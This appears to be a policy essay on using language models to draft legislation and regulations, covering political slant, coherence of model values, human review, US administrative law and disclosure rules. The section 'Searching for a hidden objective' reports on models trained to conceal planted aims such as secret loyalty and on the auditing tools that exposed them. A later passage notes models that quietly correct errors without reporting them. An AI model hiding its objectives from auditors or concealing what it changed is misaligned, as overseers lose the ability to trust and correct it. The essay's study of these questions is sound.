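The order could also create a slant. The only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer who wants federal contracts therefore has more reason to remove output that conservatives dislike than output that progressives dislike. If the developer removes too much, a draft housing rule might leave out discriminatory effects even though nobody at the agency asked for that. Supporters could reply that most measurements put models left of centre, so pressure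 from the right brings them closer to neutral. That may be true on average, but the order doesn't define a measure of neutrality, so developers can't tell when they have corrected enough.

Models from China may show the influence of a different government. Röttger and colleagues found that Qwen, a model developed mainly in China, usually wrote positively about China's political system and almost never negatively, unlike the other models they tested. Their test can't show whether official rules, the company's caution or Chinese training text caused the difference.

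### Questionnaires and essays

Many studies of political slant give a model a questionnaire written for people. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares a voter's answers with the positions of the parties. The models' answers were closest to those of left-leaning parties, particularly for larger models, and changed with the language of the questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) used parliamentary votes instead, which made it possible to place models and parties on the same map.

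Questionnaires make it easy to compare models, but few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which models' multiple-choice answers often differed from the positions the same models took in open-ended writing. For example, a model that selects "agree" on higher taxes might write a balanced essay about them.

IssueBench takes requests that real users sent to chatbots, removes the subject of each, and keeps the rest as a template, such as "write a blog about". It combines 3,916 templates with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to produce about 2.5 million prompts. In November 2024, eight models responded to about a quarter of these prompts, and another model graded each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

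When prompts were worded neutrally, each model took the same position in at least half of its texts on more than 70 percent of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Its usual position was neutral on 69 of these and one-sided on 111. Some of this one-sidedness is welcome, for example in essays on domestic violence. But the model also wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, and Americans are divided on both.

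Röttger and colleagues compared the models' texts on 20 issues with the views of US voters who had answered questions on a political website. On 17 of the issues, the texts were closer to the views of Democrats than to those of Republicans. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, but the models' texts were mostly against it.

Clear instructions usually overrode the model's default slant. When told to write a positive text, GPT-4o-mini did so consistently on 167 issues, and when told to write a negative one, it did so on 197. But it often added a point for the other side, and strong defaults were harder to override. A slant is therefore likely to matter more on points that an official's instructions don't cover than on points they clearly address.

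The eight models are about two years old, and newer ones may have different defaults. Models may also write statutes differently from essays. A model whose blog posts praise environmental policy might still write a pollution law with generous exemptions if most of the laws in its training text have them.

### Whether models hold coherent values

A slant would be more worrying if it were part of a consistent set of goals, because it could then appear in laws on many subjects. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that large models have something like such a set of goals. They required 23 models to choose between paired outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property.

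They then worked out a score for each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. In their method, the probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x scores one point more than y and each has a variance (σ²) of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. The better the scores predict a model's answers, the more coherent its choices are.

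The scores described larger models' choices better. The largest models picked A over B, B over C and C over A in fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options. Larger models' scores also resembled one another more, and the models' political preferences on 150 US policy proposals were close together. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life as highly as about ten American lives.

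Later studies found that such results depend heavily on the situation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues put similar choices inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across five models and 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the answers far more than rephrasing the question did. The median change in the implied exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into about 25 to one or four to one. The broad order of preferences between categories of outcome stayed the same.

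Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are coherent by improving one of two options step by step. For example, a model that picks a clinic treating 100 patients over a new library should also pick a clinic treating 200. They built 100 ladders, each with seven successively better options, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4's share of choices for the ladder option held steady or rose at every step in only 41 percent of the pairings of a ladder with an alternative, or 59 percent when the model could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, because a dip from 50 to 48 percent at a single step counts as a failure.

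Researchers still disagree about whether models have aims of their own. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with survey data from people and finds that advanced models converge on a concentrated core of values, though it warns that tiny changes in wording may lead a model to express opposing views. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' stated values differ substantially from their choices.

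A model can slant legislation even if it has no coherent values. But if its answers depend this much on the task, the preferences researchers measure with questions about parrots or essays about carbon are a poor guide to what it will write in a licensing law.

### Tests closer to lawmaking

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to official work, but no published test seems to score which side a model favours when it drafts a statute or rule.

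In the largest study, *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave models proposed US rules, asked how the rules should change, and compared the answers with real public comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a human comment. Most models agreed most with commenters from government, sharing up to 68 percent of their claims, and least with labour unions, where the figure was as low as 26 percent. Having a model write as a particular kind of commenter did not solve the problem.

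A single left-right score may not predict a model's position on a detailed rule, since a left-leaning score on essays would suggest that a model agrees with unions. One possible reason for the mismatch is that union comments often draw on experience of particular workplaces, and Spangher and colleagues found that the models' comments lacked such arguments.

This skew could reach a rule even if the agency's staff write every draft themselves. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that an agency had changed, and found that the agency had directly adopted the commenter's wording in about 11 percent of cases. For newly added provisions, the share was 26 percent. If thousands of people use the same model to write their comments, some of its preferences may end up in the final text.

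*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The four models shared a pattern that does not fit a left-right scale. The paper attributes this pattern to training text, because public debate covers the housing crisis and youth unemployment far more than contributory pensions or routine health spending. That is plausible, although similar training methods across developers could also produce a shared pattern. A finance ministry that asks a model for default spending shares may therefore get a budget weighted toward heavily publicized issues.

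Models can also differ in how ambitious their proposals are. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared two models' advice on Chinese social security with advice from human researchers. DeepSeek-R1's proposals were more systematic and concrete than the researchers' but costlier, riskier and harder to carry out, while GPT-4o's were vaguer and relied on fewer policy instruments. A ministry could change the scale of a reform by choosing one of these models, without noticing that it had made a policy decision.

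In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) conclude that ignorance of context is a greater risk for legislators than stable ideological bias. They gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining each one. The three best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real memoranda, as judged by another model. They did well on standard bills, such as those that carry out EU directives. For bills that arose from a particular political situation, all six models invented plausible reasons.

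They are probably right about writing explanations. But each bill's aim was settled before the model started, which left little room for a slant, and the scores measured similarity to the official text, not which side the model favoured. Someone who knows the bill's history can also catch an invented reason.

*NomicLaw* (2025) is the closest to a drafting test, because its models propose, justify and vote on rules. It studies how the models persuade one another and how often they vote for their own proposals, but not whose interests the rules serve.

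A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give a model the same vague instruction to draft a law licensing battery stores 500 times, with no system prompt and no hint of the user's opinion, and count how many drafts put the burden of proof on the applicant. They could then repeat the test for deadlines, exemptions and fines in other kinds of law.

### Searching for a hidden objective

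Anyone who collects enough drafts can usually find slants from training text by counting them. A developer could also deliberately train a model to have an aim and not reveal it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams looked for such an aim.

Later work tried the same thing with many models, in some cases using techniques from that exercise. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Further training made the models much less likely to reveal it when asked.

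An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how the agent did with plain chat and with some of the extra tools.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat, including the power to set the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had fixed | 51.6% |
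| Chat, plus many samples in which the model wrote the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjustments to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most useful tools overall worked from outside the model, though tools that read or changed its internals helped with some models. Results also varied greatly with the training. Raw text continuation succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that were trained on documents. It lost most of its advantage over plain chat on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure.

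A government that can only chat with a supplier's model is in the same position as the agent in the table's first row, which missed the behaviour in almost two thirds of runs. The government's task is harder in one way, because the agent was told there was a planted behaviour to find. But a team of experts with several months might do much better than a small model on a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour themselves, so their results are not evidence that commercial suppliers plant behaviours in their models.

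Agencies could improve their chances of detecting a model's own aims by asking for more access in their contracts. The most successful tools don't require the model's weights, but they do require the ability to have the model continue raw text or to fix the first words of its answer, which ordinary chat products may not offer. The 2025 executive order does not prevent an agency from asking a supplier for this access.

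A model's aims are also easier to find when testers know which subjects to raise. The agent reliably found flattery through ordinary conversation because the model flattered it, but an aim such as opposition to AI regulation may appear only when the subject comes up. An agency that uses an AI company's model to draft rules for AI companies has an obvious reason to test it on that subject, for instance by comparing its drafts on AI companies' liability with its drafts on drug makers' liability.

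### A slant that shows only across many drafts

A slant too small to notice in one law can still have a large effect on the statute book. Suppose a draft leaves 20 choices open, each of which can favour either applicants or the public, and that a drafter with no slant favours applicants half the time while a model does so 60 percent of the time. For n independent choices, the number that the drafter with no slant makes in favour of applicants has a standard deviation, or typical variation by chance, of √(n × 0.5 × 0.5).

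| | One draft | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Open choices | 20 | 20,000 |
| Choices for applicants without a slant | 10 | 10,000 |
| Choices for applicants with the slant | 12 | 12,000 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 71 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.9 | 28 |

If 12 of the 20 choices in a single draft lean one way, a careful reader has no reason to be suspicious, because an unslanted drafter would often produce the same result. If the same proportion holds across 1,000 drafts, chance is no longer a believable explanation. Even a dozen drafts would put the gap from an even split at about three standard deviations.

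These figures assume that the choices are independent, but real choices are not. A draft that favours applicants on the burden of proof will probably favour them on deadlines too. In the extreme case, where all 20 choices in each draft go the same way, the gap over 1,000 drafts shrinks from 28 standard deviations to about 6, which is still very hard to explain by chance. The gap could shrink much further if the drafts depend on one another, for example because they all copy one template or a new government wants lighter rules everywhere.

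The slants of human drafters partly cancel out, since one lawyer favours applicants and another favours inspectors, and so do those of lobby groups with opposing interests. The slants of different models may not cancel out. Röttger and colleagues tested eight models and found that they took very similar positions on nearly all of the 212 issues, so a legislature that switched supplier might keep the same slant.

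Detecting the slant in practice would require knowing which drafts a model had worked on. If half of the 1,000 drafts came from the model and nobody recorded which, about 11,000 choices would favour applicants. That is still well above 10,000, but it would be hard to tell whether the model or the politicians had caused the excess. Someone would also have to decide which side each choice favours, and the total would omit any choice that nobody thought to count, such as leaving out an inspection clause.

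The other requirement is a baseline, the rate at which human drafters favour applicants when they face the same choices. The 50 percent figure is only an assumption. If the human rate is 58 percent, the model's 60 percent is only two points higher, and 100 human drafts would be too few to distinguish that difference reliably from chance. A legislature could take its baseline from laws written before 2023, but those also reflect the politics of their time. Newer drafts would make a fairer comparison, provided their writers had not used a model.

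## What human review would catch and what it would miss

Nobody in an ordinary legislature or agency has the job of counting slants across hundreds of drafts. Reviewers of a law or regulation see one text at a time, and they look for different things.

Suppose a model is asked to draft a national licensing scheme for battery storage sites that is fair to business and keeps people safe. Its draft requires the agency to grant a licence unless it can show that a site is dangerous. Nobody asked for that burden of proof, but it is lawful and fits the instruction. Counsel and committees would see the clause in a bill, OIRA and commenters would see it in a regulation, and a court could see it in either.

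| Reviewer | What they look for | What they usually have in front of them | Would they question the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who gave the instructions | Whether the draft does what they asked | Their own request and the draft | Only if they had thought about doubtful sites |
| Legislative counsel | Clear wording that carries out the sponsor's policy | The sponsor's request and any draft that came with it | Perhaps, but they may take it for the sponsor's choice |
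| Committee | Political merits and legal authority | The bill, a summary and any testimony | If a witness or an opponent raises it |
| OIRA | Fit with the President's policies, other agencies' views, costs and benefits | The draft rule and the agency's analysis | If it conflicts with those policies or changes the estimated costs |
| Commenters | How the rule affects them | The proposed rule and its justification | Yes, if the people who lose by it read it in time |
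| Court | Legal authority, procedure and, for a regulation, the agency's reasons | The official record and the parties' arguments | Only if somebody sues over it |

Legislative counsel are trained to notice this kind of clause, but a finished draft doesn't show which clauses the sponsor chose. Counsel could ask whether the sponsor chose this one, though a sponsor who had never considered the matter might say yes.

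OIRA could estimate the clause's effect, such as 300 extra licences, if the agency's analysis compared it with the opposite rule. OIRA is least likely to object to a slant that happens to suit the administration.

Commenters have the strongest reason to object because they bear the consequences. But they get no chance to object before a direct final rule is published, and with a bill, they depend on the committee to hold a hearing.

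### How well people check a model's work

No published experiment seems to have tested whether officials notice a slanted default in a model's draft of a law. The closest study of legal checking is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). It covers debt collection cases in Los Angeles where the debtor never responds, so nobody argues the other side. Court staff there have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

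The researchers built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that judges whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the tool judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26 percent less time. Accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching through many pages. For example, students with the tool made 62 percent fewer errors on whether the evidence supported the stated balance of the debt. When the creditor had asked for more money than in its original complaint, they rejected 94 percent of the cases, against 61 percent for students working alone. But there were only 18 such defects, and overall accuracy on that requirement hardly changed. Students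 caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

This is good evidence that a model can help people find errors when it shows them where to look. A student could confirm a payment date by reading one highlighted line, and had a list of every requirement. A reviewer of the battery scheme would have no highlighted line, and a typical checklist might not include the burden of proof.

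People do worse in some other settings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors, and roughly the same share of the omissions. At a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Low catch rates are a bad sign for any plan that relies on staff to catch everything, though they don't prove automation bias, since people also miss mistakes in their colleagues' work.

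The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. SweetREX's review form at HUD similarly added work by requiring anyone who rejected a proposed deletion to write several sentences.

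Professional-looking text can also hide faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's, yet every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, some of which didn't exist.

Automation bias is probably weaker among experienced staff than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. HUD's lawyers know housing law and may care about the result, but a lawyer with several hundred rows to finish by Friday is likely to be more prone to the bias.

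*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on a model's wrong answers if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. Before opening the draft of the battery scheme, the official could write down who should have to prove what. That takes five minutes, and the official would then notice if the draft assumed something different.

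### When checking costs as much as the work

A reviewer can look up the citations in a draft, but nothing on the page reveals that the draft has left out a precedent that settles the question. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher argues that an agency should not use a model for a task if checking the answer takes about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a regulation is consistent with one case by reading that case. But to check a claim that the regulation is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer would have to research all of that precedent.

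The rule would limit SweetREX considerably, because SweetREX often recommends deleting a section on the grounds that no statute requires it, and a lawyer can check that only by searching other statutes.

Ascher adds that staff capacity should limit how much a model writes, and that reviewers should see the prompts behind a text. In the battery case, a reviewer who saw that the official had asked only for a "fair and safe" scheme would know that the burden of proof came from somewhere else. He also recommends asking a model the same question several times, because varying answers are a sign of uncertainty. Identical answers don't rule out a slant, since a consistently slanted model would give them too.

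A calculation with assumed rates shows why review capacity matters. If 5 percent of SweetREX's 1,083 findings at HUD wrongly marked a section for deletion, there would be about 54 mistakes. About 11 would remain if staff caught 80 percent of them, and about 38 if staff caught only 30 percent, as the doctors did. DOGE wanted 100,000 deletions across the government. With that many findings and the same 5 percent error rate, 1,000 wrong deletions would remain even if staff caught 80 percent.

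Training may steer people towards using language models for tasks they can check. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One group received a legal assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, another received the tool with only a general course on technology, and a third took the general course without the tool. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify.

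District courts with the median level of exposure to judges who had the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. That is encouraging, but appeals are a limited measure of quality because they reveal only the mistakes that a losing party notices and can afford to fight. If the tool nudged many judges towards the same reading of a vague term, appeals might not rise.

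### What a US court would ask

The Supreme Court explained in its 1983 *State Farm* decision what makes a regulation arbitrary under the APA. A regulation fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- gave one too implausible to put down to a difference of opinion or to the agency's expertise.

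Courts can apply this test strictly. In *Chamber of Commerce 2026.02.12 OPINION* (2026), a case that doesn't concern AI, a federal court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule meant to help detect illegal mergers. The court found that the commission had not substantiated the rule's claimed benefits or adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives. A model could easily write a preamble with both faults, because it can describe a benefit fluently whether or not there is evidence for it.

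Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that relies on a language model to explain how it chose the model, what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it considers them reliable. They reason by analogy from the existing requirement that agencies explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models. In their view, officials would also have to think through the policy problem themselves, consider the significant comments and remain open to changing their minds.

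Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's warning that officials may breach their duty if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries of public comments. A model's summary could be skewed too. They estimate that DOGE's plan would allow about a hundredth of a second to review each comment, which would make it hard for the agency to show that anyone had checked.

The analogy with mathematical models is convincing when an agency uses a model's output as evidence, for instance to claim that most small firms could afford a new rule. It is weaker when a lawyer has rewritten the model's draft and endorses every reason in it. The duty to keep an open mind is also hard to enforce. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met the standard for proving that an official's mind was closed.

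Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls the legal arguments against rubber-stamping "reasonable—albeit untested". DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. Following that advice would remove much of the legal problem.

The burden of proof in the battery scheme would probably survive in court. The agency could explain that safe businesses shouldn't have to wait while it studies every new storage design, which is a sensible reason even if a model wrote it after the fact. But if a commenter proposes the opposite rule, the agency has to say why it rejected the alternative, and a court can examine the answer.

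### Buying a model without learning how it was trained

An agency may not be able to give the explanation Ascher and Lewis want. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform attribute this to how agencies buy software. SweetREX, for example, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, and HUD is unlikely to know in detail how Google trained it.

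Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules. Part 12 covers commercial products and tells agencies to buy on roughly the terms other customers get. A supplier may agree to reveal its training data or records, but the agency can't easily require this. Goodwin and Salem worry that a model may have picked up a factor that Congress ruled out, such as a stereotype from an internet forum. If so, the agency has relied on that factor without knowing it.

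They conclude that an agency generally can't both buy a model under Part 12 and follow the APA when it uses the model in rulemaking. They recommend Part 15, a slower procedure in which the agency negotiates its own terms. The government has instead tried to add conditions to ordinary purchases. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed contract terms on subjects such as data control and ideological output, and technology companies objected.

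The conclusion goes too far. A court mainly examines the reasons an agency gives, not the education of its lawyers. HUD also couldn't determine from a complete list of Gemini's training data whether Gemini's drafts favour landlords. It could learn more by having the model write the same rule several hundred times and counting how many drafts favour them, which requires no special contract. But Part 15 could be worth the delay if it allowed testers to have the model continue raw text, which helped to expose planted aims in *AuditBench*.

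At the panel Newhouse covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, said that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. If nobody knows how the model reached its answer, that connection may be hard to show. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's own lawyers, in a dispute over whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a security risk, argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. Someone challenging a regulation could quote this argument against an agency that claims to have checked its model thoroughly.

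### The ruling on humanities grants

No court seems to have decided whether an agency may adopt a model's justification for a regulation. The closest ruling concerns the humanities grants that DOGE staff used ChatGPT to classify in 2025. In May 2026, the Southern District of New York (2026), a federal trial court, held that the government had cancelled the grants unconstitutionally and without legal authority. It did not decide the APA claims, so it did not apply the *State Farm* test.

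The government argued that any bias in the classifications came from ChatGPT. The court rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The court found no evidence of meaningful review, and the government couldn't name one grant the staff member had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

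Officials set the aim of cutting diversity programmes, but ChatGPT made mistakes in applying it. It flagged a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws on the grounds that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". Anyone reading that with a little care would have seen that it has nothing to do with diversity programmes. More than 1,400 grants were lost under this process, which shows that human review does little if the reviewer never disagrees with the model.

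In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) takes the ruling to mean that agencies are responsible for a model's output as they are for any other tool's. That is probably also true when the aim came from the model, provided officials adopted it, but such a case would be much harder to prove. The plaintiffs here could show the court the question that DOGE typed, but if a model put the burden of proof on the fire department without being told to, there would be no such instruction to show.

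### Fallible people and models as checkers

Ascher's essay on rulemaking also contains a good reply to much of this worry. Senior officials have always delegated work to subordinates who make mistakes, flatter the boss and leave things out, and they manage these failings with clear instructions and careful supervision.

Review by people alone is also flawed. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, while 10 percent had a different problem that should have reduced the amount owed. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which professional judges were swayed by irrelevant starting figures and by the way a question was framed. A model's draft should therefore be compared with what tired people write rather than with a perfect text.

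The comparison has limits, though, because a model may change every few months. A manager learns over the years which lawyer is careless about deadlines, but what staff learned about an old version of a model may not apply to the new one.

Models can also act as reviewers. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using them to question human interpretations and reveal bias in them. In *LawFlow* (2025), which studied agreements for setting up businesses, a model flagged that one draft didn't explain how to value shares and had no procedure for resolving disputes. A legal expert agreed that the valuation gap could cause disputes later. A similar check might have prompted the drafter of a battery law to add inspections.

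Tests on legislation are at an early stage. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used models to help detect an inconsistency in the US tax code, but it covered only one section and one type of inconsistency, with a single human evaluator. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) had a model look for vague terms and contradictions in Greek legislation. The model sometimes flagged standard legal phrases as vague, and it will probably miss circular references between two documents. Experts have not yet validated its results.

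Checking citations should be easier, but the results are still mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0 percent. If both figures describe the same set of answers, about six in ten of its warnings were false. That is tolerable if a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop reading the warnings.

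Models can also avoid an error without pointing it out. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges and received legal arguments that contained a planted error. They repeated the error in 2.9 percent of 3,832 rulings and openly corrected it in 9 percent. Most of the other rulings left it out. When the prompt stated the judge's duty, the share of open corrections rose to 25 percent. A checker that fixes one clause without reporting the error gives the drafter no reason to recheck the others.

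Models also have trouble noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models missed facts left out of clinical notes more often than other errors, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made detection good enough to use. This doesn't necessarily contradict *LawFlow*. A missing dispute procedure is noticeable by comparison with thousands of similar agreements, which a model has probably seen, whereas a missing allergy is specific to one patient.

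Slanted defaults may be even harder to catch, because there is often no correct version to compare them with. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) lists "may" in place of "shall" as an error that a model can check for in technical standards. In a statute, either word can be right, depending on what the legislature wants. A model could still list every clause that decides who must prove what, or what happens if an agency does nothing, and leave the choices to officials. A general request to find problems is less likely to work, particularly if the model checking the draft has the same biases as the model that wrote it.

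## Disclosure rules, and whether undisclosed use can be detected

A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the battery scheme's burden of proof has a reason to ask who chose it. Most reviewers will know only if the drafter tells them, because a clause written by a model looks like any other. Few rules require drafters to disclose this. Most existing disclosure duties cover the tools an agency owns, and knowing which tools it owns reveals little about who wrote a particular clause.

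### What US agencies must publish

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. OMB, the White House budget office, compiles the inventories and in April 2025 issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets the government's general policy on using AI. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that M-25-21 mainly pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly, although it also promises to maintain public trust.

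An inventory lists tools and their purposes, but not the rules that staff wrote with them. If the Treasury published 40 rules next year, its inventory entry for the drafting tool could be the same whether the tool had drafted all of them or none.

Some tools, such as SweetREX at HUD, don't appear in the inventories. An annual inventory also goes out of date quickly. *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) reported in September 2026 that HUD would start using AI within days to analyse every check that its grant recipients write. The public can learn of such a tool beforehand from an inventory only if the agency lists it as a planned use.

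The Administrative Conference, which advises agencies on procedure, favours more openness but leaves the decision to each agency. It suggests that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to make their AI systems legitimate or to help people review decisions, according to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*.

Ascher thinks the Administrative Procedure Act may already require more disclosure. Courts have long read it to require agencies to disclose the critical facts, data and assumptions behind a proposed rule, though he concedes this duty may not cover every use of AI. The hardest case is probably a clause that the model suggested and an official adopted for their own reasons, because the agency can then say it relied on the official's reasons.

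### Parliaments and other governments

Legislatures have mostly relied on advice and internal rules. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, published voluntary guidelines on AI whose principles include transparency and human oversight.

The first rules in the US Congress dealt mainly with data security. In June 2023 the House's chief administrative officer limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT, for research and evaluation only, and told them not to enter sensitive data. The Senate issued similar guidance that year, and the House adopted a broader AI policy in September 2024. A staff member could obey such limits without telling colleagues that a chatbot had drafted a bill. Outsiders can't use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to find out, because it doesn't apply to Congress.

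This silence has a reasonable precedent, since legislators have never had to say which lobbyist or intern wrote their bills. However, a lobbyist's interest is easier to look for than a bias in a model's output.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes what the tool does, how it works and how people oversee it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act instead covers individual texts. An organisation that uses AI to generate text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

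| Rule | Who must disclose | What they disclose | Does it identify a text that a model wrote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Federal agencies | Their current and planned uses of AI | No |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments | How a tool works and who oversees it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations that publish certain AI-generated texts | That AI generated or altered the text | Yes, unless the exemption for human review applies |

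The exemption probably covers most official texts, because ministries normally review what they publish and take responsibility for it. A draft law may not even count as text meant to inform the public, though a policy paper might. The exemption makes sense for errors, which a reviewer can correct, but less so for choices that a reviewer might leave in place without noticing. If a European ministry's staff only reviewed a spreadsheet and edited the drafts, as in HUD's slides, that might well qualify as human review.

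Colombia's rule for judges is stricter than any of these because they must explain what part a model's output plays in a particular decision.

### What records requests have produced

Most of what the public knows about language models in US rulemaking comes from journalists' sources and FOIA requests. An agency normally has 20 business days to respond to a request. If it misses that deadline, the requester can sue, as two legal groups have done several times.

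| Group and date | Agencies sued | Records sought | Known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Forward, 1 October 2025 | Office of Personnel Management (OPM), General Services Administration (GSA), HUD, OMB | AI in deregulation and personnel policy | Unresolved in May 2026 |
| Democracy Forward, separate suit | HUD, State Department | AI in proposed repeals, visa checks and dismissals | Complaint filed |
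| Student Defense, 2 October 2025 | Education Department | AI used to analyse public comments | Complaint filed |
| Student Defense, 4 June 2026 | Education Department | AI in rulemaking and in handling borrowers' complaints | Complaints filed |

The first suit concerns five requests from June to August 2025. The four agencies admitted in OPM's *Answer* (2026), filed jointly in January, that they had not decided any of them by the time Democracy Forward sued. The GSA had taken two months to acknowledge the request it received. The agencies denied breaking the law and argued, among other things, that exemptions protect some of the records and that the request was too vague or too burdensome.

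The delay matters because a new rule can take effect before anyone finds out how the agency wrote it. Student Defense (2025) asked the Education Department in July 2025 whether it used AI to analyse comments, and who supplied the systems. It received no response and sued in October. According to Student Defense (2026), the department had also not answered two requests about rulemaking made in February 2026 when the group sued again in June. A typical comment period would have opened and closed within those months. Delay is even more damaging at the Department of Transportation, which keeps prompts for no more than seven days.

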